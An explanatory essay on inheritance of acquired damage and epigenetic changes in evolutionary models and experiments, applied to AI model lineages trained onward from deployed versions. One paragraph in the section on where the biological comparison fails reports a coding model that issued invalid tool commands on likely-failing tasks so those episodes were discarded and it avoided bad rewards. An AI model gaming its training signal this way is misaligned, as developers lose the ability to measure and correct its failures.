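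Selection can favour undamaged individuals only if some exist, which is also a problem in small populations. Under full transmission with *s* = 0.1, only about one newborn in 22,000 inherits no injuries. A population of a few thousand would often have no such newborns, and since nothing in this example repairs injuries, its descendants could never be undamaged again. The least damaged individuals would then have one injury, and chance could eventually eliminate them too. The load in a small population can therefore keep growing despite selection.

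### How dividing cells can share damage

A single-celled organism that reproduces by splitting in two has no separate body to leave its damage in, but it can divide the damage unequally between its daughters.

Suppose damage comes in units, and a cell's chance of surviving to divide depends on how many it had at birth. Every survivor gains one more unit before dividing, and nothing repairs the damage. If the daughters share it equally, a cell born with *x* units has daughters with (*x* + 1)/2 each, and after enough divisions every cell is born with about 1 unit. This agrees with the earlier formula for the load, since each daughter receives half of the damage. If one daughter instead receives all the damage, every division also produces a daughter with none.

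| Survival of cells born with 0, 1, 2 and 3 units | Growth factor with equal sharing | Growth factor if one daughter takes all |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 1.62 |

In the first row, one unit of damage does as much harm as several. Equal sharing gives every cell one unit, and the population only just replaces itself. Unequal sharing leaves half of all newborns undamaged, and the population grows by 50 percent per generation.

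The advantage of unequal sharing is small when each unit of damage does the same harm. It arises because heavily damaged cells die more often, which removes their damage from the population. In the third row, cells tolerate one unit but die if they are born with two. Equal sharing does better there because it keeps every cell below the lethal level. Unequal sharing therefore raises growth when the first units of damage do at least as much harm as later ones, and lowers it when cells can tolerate a little damage but not a lot.

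A cell that always gives its damage to one daughter has a simple version of the barrier between germline and body. The clean daughter starts without the damage, like an egg, while the damaged daughter keeps it, like the body. But the damaged daughter can still reproduce, and it also produces a clean daughter each time it divides.

A germline can also evolve for almost the opposite reason, to preserve acquired changes. Cells pass on patterns of gene activity through *epigenetic inheritance systems*. *Epigenetic inheritance systems contribute to the evolution of a germline* models simple multicellular organisms in which several types of cell can found a new organism. Some cells acquire a beneficial epigenetic change but lose it if they specialize for other tasks. Offspring that grow from specialized cells therefore compete poorly with offspring from cells that kept the change. Mutations that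 stop specialized cells from founding new organisms can then spread, which leaves reproduction to the other cells. The existence of a germline therefore doesn't by itself show that its original function was to keep damage out.

### Incomplete resetting in germ cells

Many organisms remove or rebuild epigenetic marks in their germ cells, a process called *resetting*, but some marks survive it. The surviving marks may be errors, or selection may favour keeping some of them. *When is incomplete epigenetic resetting in germ cells favoured by natural selection?* (Uller, English and Pen, 2015) uses a simple model to show that incomplete resetting can be adaptive. Acquired states that survive resetting help offspring match their environment if conditions change rarely relative to generation time and if cues from the mother and the environment are unreliable.

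This benefit comes from a better match to current conditions. If the marks that survive resetting also include damage, it should be best to reset more of them. In the worked example, damage reduces the best share of acquired changes to pass on from all of them to 5/6.

One harmful state in worms survives resetting only part of the time. *Transgenerational inheritance of altered H3K27me3 in wild-type Caenorhabditis elegans* followed worms that had inherited an abnormal pattern of a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. In each generation, researchers selected worms with fewer than 50 offspring. The descendants reproduced the abnormal state in 30 to 40 percent of cases and rebuilt the normal one in the rest. Germ cells within a single worm differed in the same way, so one parent could have both fertile and subfertile offspring.

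If 35 percent of the descendants of affected worms remain affected in each generation, and affected worms have as many offspring as others, only about 4 percent of descendants are still affected after three generations. Affected worms are in fact less fertile, so their share would shrink faster. At this rate, resetting would largely clear a single episode of damage in a few generations. However, the cut-off of 50 offspring was arbitrary and, according to the paper, probably underestimated how often the abnormal state persisted. If every life adds new damage, the earlier formula with a share of 0.35 gives an inherited load of 0.54*d*, so newborns would inherit about half as much damage as one life adds.

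### Helpful, harmful and random changes

*A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges*, by Osmanović, Rabin and Soen, compares lineages in which acquired changes are helpful with lineages in which they are harmful. In the model, each individual has a state that can change during its life and that its offspring inherit. Its death rate rises with population size and with the square of the distance between its state and the best one. A response coefficient *v* sets whether individuals move towards the best state (negative *v*) or away from it (positive *v*). Random changes of strength *D* spread individuals out in both directions.

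If the environment is constant and the model's other rates all equal 1, the population settles at a size of

1 − *v* − √(*D* + *v*²).

With *D* = 0.01, a population without any directed response reaches a size of 0.90. A helpful response of *v* = −0.1 raises this to 0.96, and an equally strong harmful response lowers it to 0.76. The harmful response has a larger effect because it moves individuals faster the farther they are from the best state. Once *v* reaches about 0.5, the population dies out.

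When the best state jumped back and forth between two values, helpful responses again let populations recover to larger sizes and saved some that would otherwise have died out. When the jumps happened roughly once a generation, newborns often inherited a state that was farther from the new best state and died at a higher rate at first, but a strong enough response during their own lives made up for this.

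Weak harmful responses could even help when the optimum kept moving in one direction and random changes were small. These responses spread individuals out, so some were already close to the next optimum. Stronger harmful responses removed this advantage. Harm in this model means adjusting a trait in the wrong direction, which later changes can correct, whereas an injury such as a lost limb would not become useful when the environment changed.

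Osmanović and colleagues also tried to reproduce, with their model, an experiment in which yeast faced a problem it had no evolved response to. Researchers had rewired the cells so that a gene needed to make histidine, an essential nutrient, switched off when they fed on glucose. The population shrank by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for about 10 generations, then fully recovered within another 10 to 20. The model matched this pattern when cells acquired random changes and passed them on, with *v* at zero, but not when they had a helpful directed response.

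The best match used a *D* of 0.00056. Osmanović and colleagues estimate that DNA mutation would produce a *D* more than 1,000 times smaller, even if any of 1,000 sites could solve the problem. This suggests that the yeast recovered through frequent heritable changes, most of which were probably useless or harmful, and that selection kept the few that worked. A good fit doesn't identify the changes, though, and the model has several adjustable parameters. The recovery also followed one extreme challenge, so it doesn't measure the load that such frequent changes would impose in ordinary conditions.

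### An experiment with water fleas

According to the review *Molecular mechanisms regulating lifespan and environmental stress responses*, most known examples of inheritance across several generations are neutral or harmful, though some are beneficial. These examples cannot show how common each kind is in nature, because researchers may look for some effects more than others. A better test is to expose ancestors to a threat that their descendants are also likely to face, then measure whether the descendants cope better.

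Shahmohamadloo, Fryxell and Rudman (2025), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance increases trait variation but is not adaptive*, did this with the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They used eight genotypes from a Belgian lake that has toxic blooms of the cyanobacterium *Microcystis* every year. Water fleas can reproduce by cloning, so members of a line are almost genetically identical, and selection on genes is unlikely to explain differences between them that last for generations.

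The first generation ate either harmless algae or a mixture of three parts algae to one part *Microcystis*. The next two generations ate only algae. In the fourth, Shahmohamadloo and colleagues fed half of each line algae and the other half the toxic mixture. Testing great-granddaughters helps separate lasting inheritance from a mother's direct effects on her young. The experiment took 100 days and required at least 2,560 animals.

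All of the first generation fed algae survived until they reproduced, but on average only 67 percent of those fed the toxic food did. Survival rose to 97 percent in their daughters and 99 percent in their granddaughters, so most of the harm seemed to have gone. It reappeared when the great-granddaughters ate the toxic food themselves.

| Great-granddaughters on toxic food | Ancestors ate only algae | First generation ate toxic food |
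|---|---|---|
| Survival to day 7 | 79% | 59% |
| Growth by day 7 | 1.06 mm | 0.91 mm |
| Maturation rate (1 ÷ days to first brood) | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Offspring per surviving mother | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Offspring per newborn, averaged over genotypes | 1.96 | 2.23 |

Animals with exposed ancestors survived less often, grew less and matured more slowly, but the survivors had more offspring. These effects roughly cancelled out, and Shahmohamadloo and colleagues judged the overall effect on population growth neutral. Offspring counts leave out the disadvantage of breeding later, but including it hardly changes the result. The rates in the table correspond to a first brood at about 12 days with exposed ancestors and 11 days without, which gives population growth of roughly 7 and 6 percent a day, respectively. Later broods, which the experiment did not count, could alter this balance.

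Ancestral exposure also made the number of offspring more variable in all eight genotypes. This could be bet-hedging, or repeated stress may have harmed some animals more than others. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the lines through changing conditions and see whether the more variable ones grew faster in the long run.

The result counts against the idea that inherited epigenetic changes generally prepare descendants for a returning threat. Water fleas seemed likely to show such preparation because their generations are short and the blooms come back every year. But Shahmohamadloo and colleagues measured traits, not epigenetic marks, so they inferred the mechanism from the experiment's design and from earlier work that found inherited marks in *Daphnia* exposed to *Microcystis*.

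The experiment is also a limited test of the models. In the models where offspring benefit from a parent's acquired state, conditions usually persist from parent to offspring. In the experiment, two generations ate harmless food before the toxic food returned, so it did not test whether daughters born during a bloom benefit from their mothers' exposure to it.

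## When acquired traits help or hinder genetic change

In the water flea experiment, genes stayed almost the same. In nature, genes keep changing while organisms also pass on acquired states, such as chemical marks on DNA, substances in an egg or learned habits. These states change faster than genes and disappear sooner. They can keep a population alive until a useful mutation arises, but they also make that mutation less useful.

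Suppose conditions change and a population of 10,000 begins to shrink by 10 percent per generation. One newborn in a million has a mutation that would give it 1.1 offspring on average. Only about 90,000 more individuals will be born before the population dies out, so the mutation has a 9 percent chance of arising. Even if it arises, its first few carriers will probably die without descendants, so the overall chance that it saves the population is below 2 percent.

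Now suppose that inherited learning holds the population at 10,000. The mutation arises once every 100 generations, and the population survives long enough for it to appear. But if the other members already do nearly as well as the mutants, the mutation may give an advantage of only 1 percent. About 49 in 50 new mutant lines then die out, and the mutation takes about 5,000 generations to become established.

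### Equations for two channels

Day and Bonduriansky (2011), in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance*, extended the Price equation to cover both channels. Let *g* be an individual's genetic value and *h* the value of whatever else it can pass on. In each time step, an individual has *b* surviving offspring and itself survives with probability *p*, so its total contribution to the next time step is *W* = *b* + *p*. Let Δ*g*ₒ be the average difference between its offspring's genetic value and its own, and Δ*g*ₛ the change in its own genetic value if it survives. With Δ*h*ₒ and Δ*h*ₛ defined in the same way, the population averages change by

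*W̄* Δ*ḡ* = Cov(*W*, *g*) + E(*b* Δ*g*ₒ) + E(*p* Δ*g*ₛ)

*W̄* Δ*h̄* = Cov(*W*, *h*) + E(*b* Δ*h*ₒ) + E(*p* Δ*h*ₛ).

| Term | In the equation for genes | In the equation for the fast channel |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Selection on genetic differences | Selection on differences in marks, substances or habits |
| Change from parent to offspring | Mutation, usually close to zero | Marks lost or gained, and parental states copied imperfectly |
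| Change in surviving parents | Zero, because genes stay the same during life | Learning, exposure and other lifetime changes |

The two channels interact through selection. When individuals differ only slightly, selection changes the average genetic value by

*β*₁ Var(*g*) + *β*₂ Cov(*g*, *h*),

where *β*₁ is the proportional rise in fitness for each extra unit of *g*, and *β*₂ is the same for *h*. The second part means that selection on a habit also changes the genes of those who tend to have it. The first part can shrink to nothing, because *β*₁ depends on the average *h*. Once the fast channel has brought a trait to its optimum, a genetic change in the same direction no longer raises fitness.

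Day and Bonduriansky illustrate this with a trait equal to *g* + *h*, whose best value is 5. Both parts start at 1. If *h* stays at 1 in every generation, selection raises *g* to 4. In the other case, mothers influence their young through something like the food in an egg, and each newborn's *h* is 0.9 times its mother's trait. The trait then climbs from 2 to 4.1 in one generation, a change that takes about eight generations when *h* stays at 1. It overshoots to 6.7 before settling at 5, while *g* rises to 1.6 and then falls to 0.5. The population reaches the best trait value, but nine-tenths of that value comes from the mothers' influence. If one generation of mothers passed on nothing, the average trait would drop to 0.5.

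### How the fidelity of the fast channel affects genes

Fast non-genetic inheritance can also hide a useful gene completely. In another of Day and Bonduriansky's examples, a new version of a gene is beneficial only in individuals without *methylation*, a chemical mark that silences the gene. Cells normally add the mark, and offspring of an unmarked parent stay unmarked with probability *f*. The new version reaches the whole population only if *f* times the relative fitness of a rare unmarked carrier exceeds 1. If that fitness is 1.5, *f* must exceed two-thirds. If *f* is too low, the new version spreads for a while, but marks then silence every copy. The population returns to its old trait, and selection can no longer favour the new version.

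More faithful RNA inheritance does not always help genes spread. Day and Bonduriansky also modelled offspring that either inherit their parent's RNA molecules, which determine the trait, or make their own according to their genes. A beneficial new type spreads fastest at first when RNA inheritance is either very rare or nearly perfect. When it is rare, the trait reliably reflects the gene, so selection on the trait also acts on the gene. When it is nearly perfect, the trait spreads by itself and the gene follows much later. The gene may even disappear by chance while its former carriers' descendants continue to inherit the RNA it produced. At intermediate fidelity, selection cannot act reliably on either the gene or the RNA, and the new type spreads most slowly.

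An inherited habit can also create selection for a gene that would otherwise be useless. Most adult mammals can't digest the sugar in milk, but a mutation that keeps the necessary enzyme active spread among people who kept cows. In Day and Bonduriansky's model of this history, the mutation and the milk-drinking habit each reduce fitness alone but raise it together. Children copy their parent's habit, work out which habit suits their own genes, or learn from the wider population. If either change alone lowers fitness by 0.5, faithful copying helps the pair spread only when children who don't copy their parents work out the right habit less than 20 percent of the time. If they succeed more often than that, the gene spreads more readily when children learn for themselves.

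### Changing environments

*The implications of nongenetic inheritance for evolution in changing environments* (Bonduriansky, Crean and Day, 2012) reviews models of populations facing new conditions. In Csaba Pál's 1998 model, as in the general model described earlier, a fast channel of inheritance helps while a population is far from its optimum but not once it is near. Selection then favours genes that produce the best trait without that channel. Biologists call this replacement of an induced or otherwise non-genetic trait by a genetic one *genetic assimilation*. Pál and István Miklós extended the model to two fitness peaks in 1999. Heritable variation around the first peak let some individuals reach the second, and genes that reliably produced the new trait then spread.

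During a long trend such as warming, a population with a fast channel can therefore adapt even if it has no useful genetic variation. The long-term benefit is harder to predict. Bonduriansky and colleagues note that such help may weaken selection on genes, as an individual's own flexibility can. The hiding effect of learning, described earlier, works the same way, except that here the help passes to offspring.

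In the marine animal *Bugula neritina*, mothers exposed to copper produce copper-resistant larvae. In clean water, these larvae grow and survive less well than others. A gene for resistance would have an advantage only if it worked better than the mother's protection or did less harm in clean water.

None of the models that Bonduriansky and colleagues reviewed included inherited damage, but it has been observed in rats. When pregnant females were exposed to certain hormone-disrupting chemicals, their male descendants were less fertile for at least four generations. Bonduriansky and colleagues suggest that such damage could hasten a population's extinction, but could also strengthen selection against the genotypes most susceptible to it. In that case, inheriting the damage would speed up genetic change.

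### Random epigenetic mutations

Kronholm (2018), in *Role of epigenetic variation in adaptation*, distinguishes *induced* from *spontaneous* epigenetic changes. An induced change is a response to something in the environment, such as a toxin. A spontaneous change is a copying error, such as a cell failing to restore a methyl mark after it divides, and is random with respect to fitness, like a DNA mutation. Only an induced change is an acquired character in the full sense, because it depends on what the individual has experienced. Simulations of spontaneous changes can still show how unstable epigenetic inheritance affects genetic change, but they cannot show the benefit of passing on a useful response to the environment.

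Methyl marks on DNA can change spontaneously far more often than DNA mutates. For the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, Kronholm gives rates per site and generation of 2.56 in 10,000 for gaining a mark and 6.3 in 10,000 for losing one, compared with 7 in a billion for mutation. Kronholm used these rates in a model where conditions change and keeping a previously active gene switched on lowers fitness by 5 percent. A mark or a mutation can silence the gene equally well. In the model, the population adapts quickly through marks, and the mutated gene later replaces the marked one.

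When the mutated gene competes only with the active gene, its relative share grows tenfold in about 45 generations. Once most individuals have the marked gene, the mutation's only advantage is that it doesn't revert. This advantage is about 0.06 percent per generation, so the same tenfold increase takes about 3,700 generations. The marks bring most of the benefit early but then make genetic replacement about 80 times slower.

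Klironomos and colleagues (2013), in *How epigenetic mutations can affect genetic evolution*, simulated more complex cases. Each of 1,000 individuals had ten genetic and ten epigenetic variables. Epigenetic mutations occurred at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as genetic ones. Each set of variables produced a fitness value, and the individual's fitness was the higher of the two. With a single fitness peak, the epigenetic variables reached it first. The genes then drifted without selection, but genes that reached the peak eventually took over because mutations disrupted them less often.

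When the landscape had many peaks, populations with only genes got stuck on a local peak. The epigenetic channel helped populations keep improving, because fitness stayed high while genes drifted through combinations that would have been harmful on their own. This is especially easy in the model because only the better set determines fitness. In a real organism, a bad gene may still do harm when a helpful mark is present.

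Klironomos and colleagues point out that if a trait first changed through epigenetic marks, its genetic signature may appear long after the change in climate or other conditions that favoured the trait. Biologists who use DNA to date past adaptation may therefore date it too late.

### When epigenetic mutations slow adaptation

Epigenetic changes do not always speed up even the early steps of adaptation. Kronholm and Collins (2016), in *Epigenetic mutations can both help and hinder adaptive evolution*, simulated asexual populations using Ronald Fisher's geometric model. The model represents an individual as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the individual's fitness falls with distance from the optimum. A mutation moves the individual a step in a random direction. With 25 traits, a step one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum has about a 40 percent chance of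 bringing the individual closer, while a step half that distance has about an 11 percent chance. Small changes are therefore more likely to help, especially near the optimum, but each helps less.

Epigenetic mutations contributed to adaptation only if they reverted at a rate below 0.1 per generation, and so lasted more than ten generations on average. At a rate of 0.1, a variant loses a tenth of its carriers each generation, so it can spread only if it raises fitness by more than 11 percent. In one example where adaptation was faster, epigenetic mutations arose nine times as often as genetic ones and reverted at a rate of 0.02.

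When epigenetic and genetic mutations arose equally often, epigenetic mutations helped adaptation only if their effects were smaller, and slowed it if their effects were the same. One likely reason is that asexual individuals cannot combine beneficial changes from different lineages, so an unstable variant may displace a stable one and then revert. In some simulations, epigenetic mutations sped up the first steps of adaptation but left the population with lower fitness at the end. In others, they slowed the first steps but allowed finer adjustment near the optimum.

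Whether real populations benefit therefore depends on the size of epigenetic effects. Kronholm said nobody had measured these well enough to compare them with genetic effects, but expects them to cover a narrower range. Epigenetic marks can raise or lower a gene's activity, while DNA mutations can also alter proteins or duplicate genes. Some epigenetic effects could still be large, such as turning off an essential gene.

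### Marks that raise the mutation rate

The environment can also trigger changes whose direction is random. *Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms* describes simulated individuals that undergo more epigenetic mutations when their traits fit the environment poorly. These mutations improved the average fit, including when conditions cycled or moved in one direction, but helped less when conditions changed drastically. They also preserved inferior genes by hiding them from selection, as learning can.

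Danchin, Pocheville and colleagues (2018), in *Epigenetically facilitated mutational assimilation*, propose a way for induced changes to speed up genetic ones. If conditions persist, individuals in each generation have the same induced marks at the same places in their DNA. Some marks make nearby mutations more likely. Methylated cytosine, for example, can spontaneously turn into thymine, another DNA base. *DNA Methylation, Epigenetics, and Evolution in Vertebrates* puts its mutation rate at about ten times that of unmethylated cytosine. Mutations would therefore accumulate faster around the genes involved in the induced trait, and one of them might eventually produce the trait permanently. Each mutation would still be random, and the useful ones would have to spread through selection.

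A mutation near an epigenetic mark does not necessarily have the same effect as the mark. According to *Epigenetic Inheritance and Its Role in Evolutionary Biology*, such mutations are most likely unrelated to the trait that the marks produced. The proposal that mutations can reproduce a mark's effect is most plausible when the mark silences a gene, since many different mutations can also disable it. It is less plausible when the mark adjusts the gene's activity by a precise amount.

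Danchin and colleagues also simulated populations of up to 1,000 individuals, each with seven genetic and seven epigenetic bits. An individual's fitness was 1.1 if all seven genetic bits or all seven epigenetic bits were 1, and 1 otherwise. Genetic sequences mutated at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per generation, and epigenetic sequences at 1 in 10. In some versions, epigenetic bits set to 1 raised the genetic mutation rate, by a factor of at least 100 when all seven were 1.

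| Epigenetic changes | Effect on genetic adaptation |
|---|---|
| Random, with no effect on the mutation rate | Usually slowed or prevented it |
| Random, and raised the mutation rate | Sped it up |
| Always towards the best state, and raised the mutation rate | Did not speed it up |
| As above, but gave only half the fitness benefit | Sped it up |

Traits improved faster in all these versions than with genes alone. But when the induced response was perfect, individuals with the right epigenetic bits already had a fitness of 1.1, so the right genes gave them no advantage, however often mutation produced those genes. Halving the benefit of the epigenetic solution to 0.05 restored the genes' advantage. Genetic adaptation also sped up when the environment stopped inducing changes in individuals that already had the best trait. A response that is always right and has no drawbacks, the combination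 closest to ideal Lamarckian inheritance, therefore did the least to make the trait permanent.

### Experiments with algae and yeast

Kronholm describes an experiment that reduced epigenetic variation in the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. Populations grown from a single clone spent about 200 generations in high salt, high carbon dioxide or low phosphorus. Some were also given chemicals that remove methyl marks, in some cases along with a chemical that affects the proteins DNA wraps around. Treated populations adapted less to high salt and high carbon dioxide, but treatment made no difference in low phosphorus, where many populations died out. The chemicals can cause mutations, but extra mutations should have sped up adaptation to salt. The result suggests that epigenetic variation helped early adaptation, although the experiment does not distinguish induced changes from spontaneous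 ones.

Stajic, Bank and Gordo (2022), in *Adaptive Potential of Epigenetic Switching During Adaptation to Fluctuating Environments*, compared epigenetic and genetic adaptation in yeast. They used strains with the gene *URA3* near the end of a chromosome, where proteins can silence it. Yeast needs this gene to grow without the nutrient uracil, but the gene's product turns the drug 5-FOA into a poison. Removing uracil favours cells with the gene on, and adding 5-FOA favours cells with it off.

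One strain, the fast switcher, turned the gene on or off at a rate of about 1 in 100. The other, the non-switcher, lacked the silencing protein Sir3 and could adapt only by mutation, at a rate of about 1 in 100,000. Each population began with about a million cells, one switcher to every 100 non-switchers, all with the gene on. At these rates, one generation would produce about 100 switchers with the gene off and about 10 mutant non-switchers. Stajic and colleagues followed 24 populations in each environment for 16 days, or about 200 generations. The favoured state changed every one, two or four days, or stayed the same throughout.

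| Environment | Result for the fast switchers |
|---|---|
| Changed every day | Above 90% of cells in 23 of 24 populations at the end |
| Changed every two days | Above 90% in 23 of 24 |
| Changed every four days | Above 90% in 20 of 24 |
| Constant drug | Averaged 98% after 3 days, then 59% at the end |
| Constant lack of uracil | Not dominant in any population after 4 days |

Results from the changing environments supported the prediction that heritable switching wins when conditions alternate. Results from the constant drug supported the prediction of two phases, since switchers gained an early lead and then lost ground as beneficial mutations spread among their rivals. The switchers were still present after 200 generations, although a simple contest between a stable and an unstable solution might suggest that they would disappear. Fast switchers also persisted at low frequency without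 uracil, whereas a strain that switched more slowly did not coexist with non-switchers in constant conditions.

Counting the switchers overestimates their reliance on epigenetic silencing, because their genes could mutate too. To check, Stajic and colleagues added nicotinamide, which blocks the silencing proteins. Clones from the four-day environment lost their drug resistance, so they still depended on silencing. Clones kept constantly in the drug stayed resistant, as expected if they had adapted by mutation. Some clones from the one-day environment could grow under both conditions but stayed resistant when silencing was blocked, so they had apparently evolved a genetic way to switch. This fits the rule that the switching rate should match the pace of environmental change, since daily changes were too fast for the original mechanism.

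In an earlier study of these strains, published in 2019, Stajic and colleagues examined how silencing affected later mutations. According to their 2022 account, silencing gave populations an initial advantage and helped beneficial mutations spread. It also made new kinds of mutation useful, including some that changed how cells controlled the silencing instead of disabling *URA3* itself. Silencing therefore influenced both which mutations evolved and when they appeared.

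Removing Sir3 has side effects that complicate the comparison. It raises the mutation rate near chromosome ends, which would help non-switchers adapt, but it shortens cells' lives and makes them less able to survive starvation. The switching was also random, so neither yeast study tested a useful response induced by the environment.

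## What the models predict for AI systems trained onward from deployed versions

Copying an AI model's weights copies everything the model has learned, so passing on acquired changes requires no special mechanism. For each new version, a developer can continue training the version in use or start from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved before deployment. Either way, the versions form a *model lineage*, a sequence in which each model builds on the weights or outputs of an earlier one.

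| In the models of evolution | In a model lineage |
|---|---|
| What parents transmit | Weights |
| Acquired change | The change in weights from training on data collected during deployment |
| Generation | One release |
| Environment | The tasks, the users and the rules that grade the model's work |
| Lamarckian inheritance | The next version starts from the weights after that training |
| Darwinian inheritance | The next version starts from a checkpoint made before deployment |

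### A coding model updated from its own use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer onward from deployed versions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights by reinforcement learning. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it shows no significant decline.

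Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. With the updated version, 2.28 percent more edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent sooner. Cursor had previously used the method on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

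These figures show that training on deployment data helped, but they do not isolate the effect of inheritance. To isolate it, Cursor would have to train a pre-deployment checkpoint on the same data and compare the results. The older checkpoint would be at a disadvantage, because this kind of training works best on data the model being trained has produced. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for the short cycle. User feedback is therefore most useful for training direct descendants of the version that received it.

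The later versions Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. For Composer 2.5, Cursor may therefore have gone back to a parent model that had never been in its product, but it could also have trained onward from Composer 2.

### Where the comparison with organisms fails

A company usually maintains only a few lineages, so natural selection has little to act on. Selection made Sasaki and Tokoro's Darwinian agents better learners, but restarting from the same checkpoint every time can only preserve that checkpoint's ability to learn.

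Developers also choose which versions to train further, and they can discard a bad version and return to its parent, whereas an organism that inherits the wrong habit may die and end its lineage. Rare disasters of that kind dominate long-run growth rates in the biological models. For a developer, the loss is limited to a wasted training run and any harm the version did before someone noticed. Faithful inheritance is therefore less risky for model lineages than for organisms.

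The data also survive, so a developer who restarts from an old checkpoint can still train it on everything that later versions encountered. Restarting takes computing power but need not lose knowledge. This makes it more competitive with continued training than Darwinian inheritance is with Lamarckian inheritance in most of the simulations.

Finally, the environment changes in response to the model, which Rivoire and Leibler's equations do not allow for. Cursor's training of Composer at first discarded any interaction in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor responded by counting those commands as failures, a conflicting change that made a previously advantageous behaviour harmful.

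### Continuing and retraining on dated web text

If conditions usually stay the same from one release to the next, training onward from the deployed version should work better, because what that version learned still applies. Developers partly control whether this holds, since they choose the interval between releases. Suppose users' needs change at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that they stay the same between releases is e^(−interval/30 days), which is 99.3 percent for releases five hours apart and 0.2 percent for releases six months apart.

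In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continued training with retraining from scratch on web pages sorted by date. They used 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering May 2013 to July 2024. They trained language models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights. For continued training, they trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then divided the rest of its training budget evenly among the other 113 months. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on text from all the months up to its cutoff.

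The table compares the larger models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 months. *Replay* means mixing older text into the new training data.

| Training | Total tokens | Excess perplexity on earlier months | Excess perplexity on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new text only | 440 billion | 8.5% | −1.1% |
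| Continue with half replay and a falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.2% | 1.6% |
| The same | 220 billion | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Retrain every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | 3.8% |

Continued training with replay nearly matched retraining when tested on earlier text and beat it on current text, using 2.6 times less compute. Without replay, the models forgot much of what they had learned from earlier months' text. Regularization, which discourages large changes to the weights or outputs, reduced this forgetting much less than replay did.

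The saving depends on needing an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. The last of the seven retrained models used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the best continuing lineage used. A developer who needed a single model in July 2024 would have done better by training it from scratch. The retrained models were also up to two years out of date between retrainings, which partly explains their weaker results on current text.

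Retraining still did slightly better on 22 general tests of knowledge and language understanding. The last retrained model scored 50.6, and the best continually trained model scored 50.1. Li and colleagues suggest that starting with so much text from 2013 may have had a lasting effect. When they trained the 2013 checkpoint on all the later months together, instead of one after another, it scored only 49.9.

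Updating also works on larger models that have already had much more training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights on 6 billion tokens from web collections made after the models' original data ended. On questions drawn from daily news, five of the six models improved on events after that date, and five improved on earlier events. The average gain on later events was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model.

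High environmental persistence helps explain why so little was lost. About 60 to 70 percent of the web addresses in each new collection had appeared in earlier ones, so the models trained on old material along with the new. Öncel and colleagues compared the updated models with the originals, not with retrained ones, so their results show that updating is useful and takes little compute, but not that it works better than retraining.

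Developers usually turn a *base model*, which has only been trained to predict text, into a product by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on narrower data such as examples of following instructions. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model and then repeating the fine-tuning. In the two models they tested, the new knowledge survived fine-tuning. This procedure is closer to a germline than to full Lamarckian inheritance, because only the base model passes on its weights, while the version people use, like the cells of the body, has no descendants.

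They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the changes from training in small separate matrices and leaves the parent's weights untouched. With large enough matrices, the models learned about as much as they did from ordinary training. A developer can later remove these changes or add only part of them. Adding half would correspond to a transmission rate of one half for the weights, although behaviour may not change by half.

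Training onward from an existing model can work better than starting from scratch, even when the new conditions look very different. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that *TinyLlama*, a model with 1.1 billion weights trained mainly on English, scored 27.1 on a set of Portuguese tests after further training on Portuguese. A model of the same design trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7. Switching languages is evidently a compatible change, since much of what a model learns from English also helps with Portuguese. The comparison leaves out the trillion tokens *TinyLlama* had already trained on, which is reasonable for a developer who can download it for free.

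### Conflicting changes without a cue

Training onward from the deployed version should bring slower adaptation than restarting from an older checkpoint when new conditions penalize what the deployed version learned and nothing in the input reveals the change, as was the case for de Bruin and colleagues' robots when they had no direction sensor. For model lineages, the older checkpoint must also have a weaker tendency toward the outdated behaviour. If users come to dislike a style that they rewarded last month, a checkpoint from before deployment may have no strong style and adapt sooner. If a country elects a new president, the older checkpoint has no such advantage, because it contains the same outdated fact or an even older one.

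No one has yet tested this prediction directly. To do so, researchers would have to reverse a rule between releases without signalling the reversal, then train both the deployed version and its pre-deployment checkpoint on the same new data. They would also have to vary how many releases each rule lasted, since a single reversal might only show how quickly each model recovers.

The closest evidence comes from subjects that change at different speeds. Li and colleagues tested their models on the documentation of two programming libraries, NumPy (dating from 1995) and PyTorch (released in 2016). The figures are again excess perplexity for the current period.

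| Training | NumPy | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on new text only | 7.3% | −0.2% |
| Continue with half replay | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Continue with equal shares from every month so far | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Retrain every two years | 0.8% | 5.9% |

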